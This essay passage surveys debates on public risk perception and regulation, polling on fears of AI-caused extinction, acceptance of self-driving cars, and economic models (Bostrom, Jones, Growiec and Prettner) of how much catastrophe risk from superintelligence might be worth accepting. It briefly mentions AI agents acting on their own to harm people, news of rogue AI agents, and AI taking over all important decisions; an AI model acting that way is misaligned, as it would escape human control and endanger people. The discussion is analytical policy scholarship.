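Cass Sunstein, who from 2009 to 2012 ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, thinks governments should generally resist public fear. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), he argues that when a risk arouses strong emotion, people focus on the bad outcome and pay little attention to how unlikely it is. One of his main pieces of evidence is an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. Students would typically pay 1 dollar to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing 20 dollars,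 and 18 dollars to avoid a 99 per cent chance. To avoid a painful electric shock, they would pay 7 dollars at 1 per cent and only 10 dollars at 99 per cent. A government that responded to this kind of fear would spend almost as much to prevent a very unlikely harm as a nearly certain one.

Sunstein wants expert agencies and cost-benefit analysis to keep public alarm from directly shaping the law. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, add that fear leads people to exaggerate the benefits of precautions. However, the shock experiment used hypothetical choices, and the chance of a shock was much higher than that of a reactor accident.

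Paul Slovic, whose rating studies identified dread risk, replies that lay people often judge a hazard by whether anyone asked for their consent, who benefits and who is in control, rather than by the number of deaths. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues argue in *Fear of Democracy* (2006) that views of risk also express beliefs about how society should work. People who value equality tend to worry about the dangers of industry, while people who value individual enterprise tend to dismiss them. On their account, an expert who calls one side's view an error is deciding a political question as if it were a technical one. They concede that the best defence of Sunstein's approach may be that it keeps such divisive politics out of the law, but they would rather find procedures that let the public decide rationally and with respect for people's differences.

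The two sides disagree mainly about whether the public's priorities come from different values or from mistakes about facts. Friedman's survey supports Slovic, because respondents knew fairly well which hazards killed more people and still prioritised the unfair ones. HSE's limits show that a regulator can account for consent openly, as a factor of ten that anyone can criticise.

Values do not explain everything, though. People don't consent to the natural carcinogen in peanut butter any more than to a synthetic food colouring, so consent cannot justify treating them differently. The cultural argument also makes it harder to defend deferring to the public. Even if someone's political outlook determines whether they believe that buried nuclear waste will leak, the belief is still a claim about geology and can be wrong.

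The political scientist Howard Margolis also disputes Slovic's account. In *A New Account of Expert/Lay Conflicts of Risk Intuition*, he argues that people often cite trust and consent to explain a fear they already have, and that the fear persists because they notice the danger but not the burden of avoiding it. His best example comes from New York in 1993, when the city kept its schools closed to check them again for asbestos. Parents supported this at first, but after a few weeks with their children at home, many wanted the schools open. They had no more control over asbestos than before and little reason to trust the city more, but they had experienced the burden of the closures. This is a single case, and the inspectors' findings may have reassured some parents.

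Fischhoff would make fairness a condition of approval, accepting a technology only if its benefits outweighed its risks for every member of society. People living near a dangerous plant would have to share in its gains, whereas cost-benefit analysis can approve a plant that makes society richer but leaves its neighbours worse off. Fischhoff accepts that his condition would need compromises, because any technology used by millions of people harms somebody, and a strict version would block almost everything.

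More recently, Adam Finkel and Branden Johnson have proposed asking ordinary people which risks and costs are too small to matter and using their answers in regulation. Shrader-Frechette (2024) sees many strengths in this but asks whether respondents understand the numbers well enough. She also points out that a risk that looks insignificant for one chemical may be significant once people's exposure to many chemicals adds up.

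### The precautionary principle

People who want strict treatment of new hazards often appeal to the precautionary principle. Governments adopted a modest version in the Rio Declaration at the 1992 United Nations environment conference. Under this version, scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective protection where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. In 1998, a group of scientists and activists adopted a stronger version at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin. It puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out an activity, which would extend screening from drugs and reactors to every technology that might do harm.

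Sunstein's main objection to the strong version of the precautionary principle is that it forbids every option. It rules out nuclear reactors because they might melt down, but it also rules out the coal plants that replace them because their pollution kills people, as happened after Germany closed reactors. The principle seems to give an answer only because people apply it to the hazard they have noticed and ignore the others.

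In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued more broadly that societies become safer by trying new things, finding out which ones cause harm and correcting them. A society that demands proof of safety in advance, he argued, gives up this knowledge and keeps its old hazards. *Redistributing Risk* (Whipple, 1985) gives examples. Objectors delayed new power stations over risks smaller than those of the dirtier stations they would have replaced, while the use of firewood, by nearly all accounts the most hazardous fuel, was growing quickly. The United States banned the sweetener cyclamate and kept saccharin, though animal tests suggested that saccharin was more dangerous. Canada banned saccharin and kept cyclamate.

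Wildavsky also argued that wealth saves lives, so a costly rule can kill people by making them poorer. Whipple tried to quantify this effect. American life expectancy at 35 rose by 2.8 years between 1970 and 1983, and the demographer Samuel Preston estimated that about 16 per cent of such gains come from rising income. By that estimate, rising income added a little under half a year and prevented roughly 50,000 deaths a year. Whipple also cites a German estimate that producing and installing 33 million dollars' worth of safety equipment causes about one death, so spending more than this per life saved would do net harm. Preston himself called his estimate highly uncertain, and Whipple worked for the electricity industry's research institute. The argument is persuasive against rules that cost billions per life saved, but not against a rule like the one on car restraints.

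Huber's remedy was to compare each new product with whatever it would replace. In 1983, being safer than saccharin was not enough for the FDA to approve a new sweetener. The agency had also banned a type of plastic bottle that leaked traces of a carcinogen, without considering injuries from exploding glass bottles. Similarly, *A new approach to the classification of carcinogenicity* (2022) warns that when the EU classifies a chemical as a carcinogen, the resulting controls may push manufacturers towards a less-studied replacement that proves more harmful.

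Defenders of precaution reply that waiting for proof has also killed people. Bunk's *The Failures of Risk Assessment* argues that industry promoted numerical risk assessment so that agencies could not act until they knew how many people a hazard would harm. Asbestos is their strongest example. Viscusi, who criticizes many chemical rules, agrees that the United States long regulated asbestos laxly even though its risks were large and cheap to reduce.

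Huber's own explanation of the old-new division also gives a reason to be strict early. If established industries can resist regulation, the best time to control a hazard is before it has an industry behind it. But people know least about a technology's harms when it would be easiest to control, a difficulty David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

Whether strict screening saves lives depends mostly on how much harm a technology could do before people recognised the problem and stopped it. Suppose screening delays each new product by three years, and an average product would save 50 lives a year by replacing something more dangerous. Each delay then results in 150 deaths that the product would have prevented. If a hidden defect would kill 3,000 people before anyone noticed, and screening would find it, screening saves lives on balance when more than 1 product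 in 20 has such a defect (150 ÷ 3,000). If people would notice the defect after 30 deaths and withdraw the product, screening leads to more deaths than it prevents, even if every product has the defect. This supports strict screening for delayed or irreversible harms, and much lighter treatment for new products whose failures are quick, visible and easy to reverse.

Drug regulators reduce the harm from hidden defects by testing in stages. A company usually gives a new drug to a few dozen volunteers, then to a few hundred patients, then to a few thousand, and reports side effects after it goes on sale. The trials can miss rare harms, since a side effect that strikes 1 patient in 10,000 has only about a 26 per cent chance of appearing in a trial of 3,000. But testing in stages lets people learn from small failures, as Wildavsky wanted, while limiting how many are exposed to each one. It works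 only for hazards that can harm a few people before they harm everyone.

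## Do people see advanced AI as a dreaded new hazard?

Testing a drug in stages works because harm to the first patients reveals the danger to everyone else. An AI catastrophe, meaning an event caused by advanced AI that kills a large share of humanity or all of it, might come without such a warning. Advanced AI is also new, and most of the people it could affect have no say in how companies build it. Based on the rating studies, one would expect the public to dread it and want it strictly controlled. American polls from 2026 do show broad support for control and growing fear of extinction, but very few voters count AI among the issues that matter most to them.

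### How AI compares on control, benefit and catastrophe

Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, describe AI as "prototypically high in novelty and low in perceived controllability". They take this from earlier research and did not have people rate AI on the standard questionnaire, but recent polls support the part about control. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a September 2026 AP-NORC poll in which eight in ten Americans thought the government should prioritise keeping AI under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the same poll, 52 per cent worried more about people using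 AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent worried more about AI agents doing harm autonomously.

Users can see only part of the hazard. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, gave 960 Americans scenarios in which a fictional chatbot went wrong. Participants widely recognised failures that show up in a chatbot's answers, such as made-up facts, but often missed those caused by how developers collect data or design the system. Hazards that people cannot observe score high on unknown risk, and the faults that could lead to an AI catastrophe would probably arise in design and training, where users cannot see them.

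People judge AI more favourably when they expect benefits from it. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) surveyed about 1,100 people in Germany, who rated 71 statements about what AI might do. In a model of how good or bad they found each development overall, benefit had a weight of 0.71 and risk −0.50, so risk counted for about 70 per cent as much as benefit. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), risk counted for only half as much as benefit, and academic AI experts saw lower risks and larger benefits than the public did. Both surveys covered everyday uses as well as alarming ones, so they are a weak guide to how people weigh the benefits of AI against extinction.

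"AI" also covers many different hazards, whereas a nuclear reactor does much the same thing wherever it is. Dong, Conway and three colleagues surveyed 500 people in each of 20 countries about AI in six occupations, including doctors, judges and care workers. People feared AI more in a job the further it seemed to fall short of the human qualities they thought the job needed. Someone can therefore be happy with an AI journalist and frightened of an AI judge.

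Some fear of AI seems to come from a general tendency to worry. Rafe and colleagues sorted the 5,255 American adults in a Pew Research Center survey into four groups by their pattern of answers about AI. The most alarmed group made up 29 per cent of the public. The more worried a group was about AI, the more serious it thought speeding, drunk driving and other road hazards were in its own community. If people feared AI mainly because it is new, we would have little reason to expect the groups most worried about it to be more worried about drunk drivers too.

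AI has usually ranked below older catastrophic hazards. It came 88th of 100 in Friedman's survey of spending priorities, well below nuclear war. In an American survey in April 2023, 42 per cent thought nuclear war was the most likely cause of human extinction, while 4 per cent thought AI was, the lowest share of the five threats named. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, asked British adults to list the three most likely causes without suggesting any. Climate change appeared in 58 per cent of lists, nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction in 42 per cent, pandemics in 37 per cent and AI in 9 per cent, about the same as natural disasters.

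The gap has probably narrowed since, at least in the United States. Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that wants more public awareness of such risks, has asked Americans for three likely causes of extinction. According to its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, the share who listed AI rose from 7 per cent in December 2022 to 15 per cent in April 2024, 24 per cent in December 2025 and 34 per cent in 2026. With samples of 300, a rise from 24 to 34 per cent would happen by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. The participants were paid online survey takers, and the group itself puts little weight on the exact 34 per cent figure. The rise is more believable than the level because the method was the same each time. The latest increase came after a summer of news about rogue AI agents, which fits Slovic's idea that people treat an event as evidence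 about what may happen next.

### Many fear extinction, but few vote on it

In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), the online magazine The Argument reports its poll of 3,008 registered American voters, carried out between 29 May and 3 June. Of these, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6 per cent named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of those polled thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

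On these figures, about 2 per cent of voters thought extinction likely and named AI as a top issue (27 − 25), while another 4 per cent named AI but did not think extinction likely. So AI was a top issue for about 7 per cent of the voters who expected extinction (2 ÷ 27) and about 5 per cent of everyone else (4 ÷ 73), a gap that rounding could explain. Believing that AI will probably end humanity made almost no difference to whether voters gave it priority, and most of the voters who named it presumably had something else in mind, such as jobs.

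Polls from September 2026 show the same contrast. The table adds Quinnipiac's poll, the AP-NORC poll described in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026), and a poll covered in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026).

| What people said | Source | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll | 73% |
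| AI is developing too fast | Bull | 64% |
| Fear that AI could end humanity | Common Dreams | 63% |
| AI listed, unprompted, among three likely causes of extinction | Existential Risk Observatory | 34% |
| Extinction from AI is likely | The Argument | 27% |
| AI is one of my top two issues | The Argument | 6% |

Priorities had changed little by the midterm elections in November. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) lists the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran as voters' top concerns. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that living costs ranked well ahead of AI in an AP-NORC survey.

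Despite the low ranking, many people want something done about AI. Quinnipiac found that 86 per cent of Americans would make AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. When it offered four options for the pace of development, 30 per cent chose stopping work on powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent chose slowing down. But Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that 51 per cent of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, so the issue can matter to voters without helping them choose between candidates.

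### Does using AI make it less frightening?

Fear of extinction from AI has risen as chatbot use has spread, even though people often stop fearing hazards they have lived with for years. Millions now use chatbots every day. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025) lists familiarity among the main influences on how risky AI built for particular tasks seems, but the rise in fear of extinction suggests that use alone does not calm people.

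Concern has also risen unevenly. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent. Both groups have had access to the same chatbots, so the difference probably comes from politics. This fits the argument of Kahan, Slovic and colleagues that views of risk express beliefs about how society should work.

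Li and colleagues cite earlier research on ChatGPT in which people who had used it tended to see its benefits, while people who knew more about it saw greater risks. Using a chatbot makes it familiar, but gives people little experience of the much more capable, unstoppable system they fear.

### How the question changes the answer

Some of the fear in polls comes from how the question is asked. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities asked Americans to rate the likelihood of extinction from AI on a scale in words, and an estimated 66 per cent chose "not at all likely". In June Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,407 people for a percentage instead. The average answer was 26 per cent, the median was 15 per cent, and the most common was about 1 per cent. Opinion can't have changed that much in two months. The June question covered the period up to 2100, whereas the April survey covered the next 10 and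 50 years, but the format must explain much of the difference, because people who would have called extinction "not at all likely" now had to pick a number.

The same June survey found that 59 per cent agreed with a statement, signed by many AI researchers and company leaders, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Yet 68 per cent worried "only a little bit" or less about AI's effects on their daily lives. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examines the 26 per cent who disagreed. Their most common reason, given in 36 per cent of answers, was that other problems, particularly climate change, mattered more.

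People can easily agree that something is a priority when they don't have to rank it against other problems. Coleman and colleagues found that Americans gave extinction from any cause a much lower priority when they ranked it against other issues than when they were asked about it alone. So the contrast in The Argument's poll is not unique to AI. Prompting cannot explain the rise in the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys, however, because the survey question does not mention AI.

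### Remote dangers and close ones

Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's polling, thinks the danger will stay theoretical for voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives. The magazine's poll gives this some support, since voters opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI. Extinction also seems distant to many people who think it could happen. In the April 2023 survey, 9 per cent thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22 per cent thought so within 50.

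In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), campaigners who want the public to press for AI regulation tested messages on 1,063 people. Extinction was the weakest theme in every demographic group, and risks to jobs and children were the strongest. The campaigners give three reasons: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They argue that nuclear war was different because by the 1980s everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions remembered the bombing of their own cities.

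Their first reason is doubtful, since a large replication project published in 2022 failed to reproduce a classic experiment on how reminders of death change people's attitudes. The third is more plausible, but people do not worry mainly about themselves. In *What's scaring people about AI?* (Travis M.), 55 per cent of participants were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, and only 2.4 per cent were more worried for themselves than for society. The top three of 16 concerns were misinformation, scams and authoritarian control, which already happen but are not purely personal.

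Other evidence also suggests that people give more weight to present harms. DIZH, a research initiative of Zurich's universities, describes three online experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants worried more about immediate harms such as job losses and discrimination than about threats to humanity, and reading warnings of catastrophe did not reduce their concern about the immediate harms. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that the share of American workers who feared that technology could make their jobs obsolete rose by seven points to 27 per cent between 2025 and 2026.

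But concrete harms have not made AI a leading issue either. Only 6 per cent of voters named it for any reason, though a worker who fears losing a job to AI may answer "the economy" instead.

### Before and after a lecture

In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard University on why advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience also asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys taken before and after the event, which asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if AI companies could proceed largely unimpeded.

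About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered both surveys. The median answer rose from the 40–60 to the 60–80 per cent band, and the average from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it. The table leaves out the one person who had never heard the arguments before.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
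|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% |

Newcomers changed their estimates most, as one would expect of people hearing an argument for the first time. The fall among experts comes from two people and could easily be chance. People who choose to attend an evening talk with that title are not typical. Before it began, their median estimate was already about ten times the 5 per cent that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. There was no comparison group, and some may have answered as they thought the speaker wanted. The second survey came straight after the event, so nobody knows whether the change lasted.

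The lecture provides even less evidence about priorities. Before it, 93 per cent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and afterwards 96 per cent did. Agreement with the same statement had been much lower in other groups, including American voters in 2023 (70 per cent) and Harvard undergraduates in 2024 (about 40 per cent). Kestin and Soares did not ask anyone to rank AI against other issues, so their results cannot show whether a higher estimate of the risk would change how people vote.

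### People who expect the world to end

Some of the people who tell pollsters that AI will end humanity may expect the world to end anyway. The psychologist Matthew Billet and three colleagues studied beliefs about the end of the world in 1,409 American adults, including Catholics, Protestants, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people. Nearly a third believed that the world would end in their lifetime (Petrova 2026, *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*).

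Billet's questionnaire covers how soon people expect the world to end, whether they think humans will cause it, whether they think God or another supernatural force will, how much influence they feel they have over it, and whether they see it as good or bad. Each participant then read about one of five kinds of global risk, such as nuclear war, pandemics or unregulated AI. They rated how severe it was and said whether they would support extreme measures against it, such as martial law or spending a massive part of the national budget.

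People who thought the end of the world was near rated the risks as more severe and were more willing to support extreme measures. Those who expected humans to cause it also rated the risks as more severe, while those who expected a divine cause were less willing to support extreme measures. People who thought the end would be good tolerated more risk but also supported more extreme action, which puzzled the researchers. Billet told the German broadcaster DW (2026) that people who believe they have a part to play and that a utopia will follow can tolerate threats that distress others.

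These patterns held after the researchers controlled for neuroticism, conservatism, conspiracy thinking and religious fundamentalism, but they are correlations. They also combine answers about five kinds of risk, with about 280 people assigned to each, so the pattern for AI alone could differ. If they do apply to AI, part of The Argument's 27 per cent may reflect a general expectation of doom that people would express about any threat a pollster named, and some of those voters may see no point in trying to prevent an end they believe God has ordained. The link between nearness and support for action also fits Jain's view that AI will matter more to voters once the danger seems close.

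### How safe must a self-driving car be?

Extinction has no death rate to compare with an ordinary hazard's, but self-driving cars do the same job as human drivers, and researchers can count the crashes of both. Road crashes killed an estimated 36,640 people in the United States in 2025.

In 2019 Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu published a survey of 499 people in China. Each person saw a level of traffic risk, from either self-driving or human-driven cars, and decided whether it was acceptable. For each kind of car, the researchers fitted a line relating the share of people who accepted a risk to the logarithm of that risk. They then compared the levels of risk that the same share of people accepted. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that each tenfold rise in risk cuts acceptance by 20 percentage points, and that acceptance of self-driving cars is 13 points lower at every level of risk.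 A self-driving car must then be 10^(13/20) ≈ 4.5 times as safe as a human-driven one to be equally acceptable.

Respondents would tolerate the risk of self-driving cars if the cars were four to five times as safe as today's drivers. Half of the respondents would find the risk broadly acceptable only if it were about 100 times lower than the current traffic risk. Britain's safety regulator uses the same two levels. If every American car drove itself and was twice as safe as today's drivers, about 18,300 fewer people would die each year, but the cars would still not be safe enough for people to tolerate the risk.

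In three studies with 4,566 people, published in 2021, Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan identified two reasons why people want self-driving cars to be much safer than the average driver. People distrust algorithms that make decisions humans usually make, and most people think they drive better than average. Someone who believes they are three times as safe as the average driver will want a car at least that safe before letting it drive. Shariff and colleagues treat this belief as a bias, and for many people it is, but some of the demand is reasonable. The average includes drunk and reckless drivers, so a sober, careful person really is safer than average and would gain less from switching.

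Robotaxis, or self-driving cars for hire, may already meet the lower standard. In 2025 Waymo researchers reported that, over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, the company's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would be expected to have on similar roads. By that measure they were nearly seven times as safe (1 ÷ 0.15). But the company analysed its own record, and so few serious crashes occurred that the true figure could be much lower. The distance was also too short to compare deaths, because human drivers would be expected to have less than one fatal crash over that distance.

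People seem to become more accepting of self-driving cars as they gain experience with them, though slowly and mostly where the cars operate. In San Francisco, where Waymo's cars are common, a local political group found that support for robotaxis rose from 44 per cent of voters in 2023 to about two-thirds in 2025. Nationally, the motoring organisation AAA found that only 13 per cent of drivers would trust a self-driving car in early 2025, up from 9 per cent a year earlier, and about six in ten were afraid to ride in one. The market research company J.D. Power found that about three-quarters of people who had ridden in a robotaxi were confident in the technology, compared with a fifth of those who had not. Some of that gap must exist because nervous people avoid robotaxis, so it overstates how much a ride changes people's opinions.

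A single accident involving a self-driving car still draws far more attention than it would if a human had been driving. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, and the federal road safety agency opened an investigation. Waymo replied that its car had braked to under 6 miles an hour before the impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. The investigation was reasonable, because every Waymo car runs much the same software and a fault in one could be in all of them. Whether such a reply reassures people probably depends on whether they trust the company. In the survey that Rafe and colleagues analysed, people's trust in AI explained how they compared AI drivers with human ones, but their level of worry about AI did not.

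## How much AI risk would be worth accepting to escape ordinary death?

Researchers can judge a self-driving car against the human driver it replaces. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes a similar comparison for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. Superintelligence might kill everyone, but if it served human interests, it might also cure heart disease, cancer and the other effects of ageing, which will otherwise kill almost everyone now alive. Bostrom asks how large the risk from superintelligence could be before it outweighed these ordinary hazards, and concludes that it could be very large. His conclusion shocked some of his admirers, because his earlier work had helped make human extinction a serious academic subject.

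### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, whereas critics of rapid AI development often compare it to Russian roulette. Without surgery, the patient will probably survive any given day but is likely to die within months. Surgery might kill the patient at once or add many healthy years. Bostrom thinks humanity is in a similar position, because about 170,000 people die every day and avoiding superintelligence does nothing to stop that.

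The simplest version of the argument allows only two choices, launching superintelligence now or never. Bostrom estimates that people alive today have about 40 years left on average, since world life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He assumes that after a successful launch, medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. At that rate the average person would live for another 1,400 years or so (1 ÷ 0.0007). If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

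(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. If success gave people only 60 years instead of 40, x would have to be below 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. Bostrom also allows for a better life as well as a longer one. If each year after success were worth two of today's, the 33 per cent would rise to 67 per cent (1 − 40/120).

The 97 per cent figure is the break-even point for average life expectancy, but Bostrom does not recommend launching at that risk. Such a launch would almost certainly kill eight billion people, with a 3 per cent chance that they would instead live for many centuries. He writes that the analysis "does not on its own imply" any particular policy. But the paper can be read as making a stronger claim, because it labels its thresholds "Acceptable AI-risk" and its abstract describes high chances of catastrophe as "often worth accepting".

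### How long to wait

Patients can also postpone an operation until surgeons get better at it. Bostrom's later models let people delay the launch while researchers make AI safer. Each year of delay lowers the risk of catastrophe, but some people die who would otherwise have lived to see the launch. If people die at a rate m₀ before the launch and m₁ after it, and the risk of catastrophe falls at a rate r, the best time to launch is when that risk has fallen to

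(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

Bostrom uses death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400 a year. If safety research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, r is 0.105 (−ln 0.9), and people should launch once the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. The table applies the formula to other rates of progress.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
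|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Long delays make sense only when safety research moves at a moderate pace and the starting risk is high. If research is very slow, waiting achieves little, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

These waits are probably too short even on Bostrom's own terms. The model assumes a death rate of 1/40, or 2.5 per cent a year, but 170,000 deaths a day among 8.2 billion people is about 0.76 per cent. The model spreads deaths evenly over people's lives, whereas most come in old age, so it overstates how many people would die during a short delay. If we use the real death rate and the risk falls by a tenth each year, people should launch when the risk reaches about 6 per cent, not 19. The death rate of people now alive will rise as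 they age, which shortens the wait, but from a starting risk of 50 per cent it would still be 15 years or more instead of nine.

Safety research may also speed up once researchers have the dangerous system in front of them. Bostrom models this as a period before the system exists, a burst of rapid progress once it does, and then a long slowdown. In most of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause for a few months to a few years after the system exists. Sometimes it is also better to reach that stage sooner. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In a further version, researchers test the system repeatedly, and it fails each test with a probability equal to the current risk. The best time to launch then depends on the results, coming earlier if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing.

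This is the same logic as testing a drug in stages, but Bostrom chose the rates of progress for illustration, and nobody has measured them. The model also assumes that a dangerous system does no harm while people study it, and that whoever controls it will act on bad test results. Bostrom adds that a real pause could push AI work into militaries or less careful countries, let computing power pile up so that progress jumps when the pause ends, or turn into a permanent ban.

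### What moves the threshold

The 97 per cent threshold depends on valuing a year of life in the 32nd century as much as next year. Many people would discount years that far away. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a life with a constant annual death rate m is worth 1 ÷ (m + 0.03) years. The 40 years people have now count as 18.2, and the 1,400 years after success count as 32.6. Launching immediately is better than never launching if the risk is below 1 − 18.2/32.6, or about 44 per cent. Even a life that never ended would count as 33.3 years, which would raise the threshold only to about 45 per cent.

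Bostrom also considers risk aversion, observing that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them. He models this by valuing each further year of life a little less than the one before, using a figure from health economics. For the choice between now and never, with 3 per cent discounting, this lowers the threshold from 44 to about 35 per cent.

None of these calculations includes a dread premium. Suppose each person counts being killed by AI as losing an extra 40 years, which makes it twice as bad as dying of something else today. Launching is then worthwhile when

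(1 − x) × 1,400 − 40x > 40

so x must be below 1,360/1,440, or 94 per cent. If success brings only 60 years, the same premium cuts the threshold from 33 to 20 per cent (20/100). The table adds the discounted cases, in which the extra loss is 18.2 discounted years.

| Life after success | Threshold | Threshold if death by AI is twice as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% | 94% |
| 1,400 years, 3% discounting | 44% | 28% |
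| 60 years | 33% | 20% |
| 60 years, 3% discounting | 15% | 8% |

Treating death by AI as twice as bad as another death is a larger premium than the 20 to 50 per cent that best fits the surveys on cancer, yet it barely lowers the acceptable risk when the gain is 1,360 years. It lowers that risk much more when the gain is modest, either because success adds few years or because people discount them. Someone would have to regard death by AI as about 300 times as bad as another death to lower the acceptable risk from 97 per cent to 10. So anyone who accepts Bostrom's figures for longevity, counts only people now alive and does not discount can't reject a 10 per cent risk on grounds of dread alone.

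### When the prize is wealth

Economists have usually measured the benefit of AI in consumption instead of years of life, and their answers depend mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, which they call the curvature of utility. With a curvature of 1, known as log utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, so well-being can grow without limit. With any curvature above 1, each doubling adds less than the last, and well-being approaches a ceiling.

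The best-known model is in *The AI Dilemma* (2024), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. A planner can run an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing extinction. The planner decides how many years to run it before switching it off for good. The planner should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, which is the ratio of the 10 per cent gain to the 1 per cent risk. Jones assumes that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption at the start.

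As people get richer, they value staying alive more relative to consuming more, and the curvature of their utility function determines how fast this happens. With log utility, the ratio of the two values rises from six to ten only after consumption has grown 55-fold (e⁴), which takes 40 years.

| Curvature | Years before the planner stops AI | Rise in consumption | Chance of extinction by then |
|---|---|---|---|
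| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6-fold | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3-fold | 2% |

A planner with log utility (a curvature of 1) would accept a one-in-three chance of killing everyone, while one with a curvature of 2 would accept about one in 23. Most empirical estimates of curvature are above 1. The tolerable risk is much higher when Jones also lets AI reduce ordinary deaths, because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra spending does. This brings the model closer to Bostrom's.

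In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) model a planner choosing between a world that grows at 1.75 per cent a year without an AI takeover and one in which AI takes over all important decisions. The takeover either kills everyone immediately or leads to much faster growth for ever. With growth of 30 per cent a year and 3 per cent discounting, the planner would accept a risk of up to 45 per cent with log utility, 0.28 per cent with a utility curvature of 1.5, and about 0.001 per cent with a curvature of 2. (The paper's text gives the middle figure as 0.0028 per cent, but its table shows 0.0028 as a proportion.) With a curvature of 0.7, the planner would accept any risk short of certainty, because the value of success is infinite.

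The tiny figures depend as much on how well off people are assumed to be today as on curvature. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times as much as someone whose life is no better than being dead. With a curvature of 1.5, people would already have 99.5 per cent of the greatest well-being that any amount of wealth could bring. AI could add at most half a per cent, so nobody should risk much more than that to get it. If people today consumed only 100 times as much as that person, the same calculation would give a tolerable risk of about 6 per cent. Jones makes a less extreme assumption about how well off people are. With a curvature of 2, it implies that they have about six-sevenths of the greatest possible well-being, so even unlimited wealth would not justify a one-off risk above 1 in 7.

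Using these models therefore requires judging how good life already is compared with how good it could be. People in rich and poor countries would judge this differently, as would healthy and sick people. Growiec and Prettner prefer a curvature above 1 and conclude that the world spends far too little on making AI safe.

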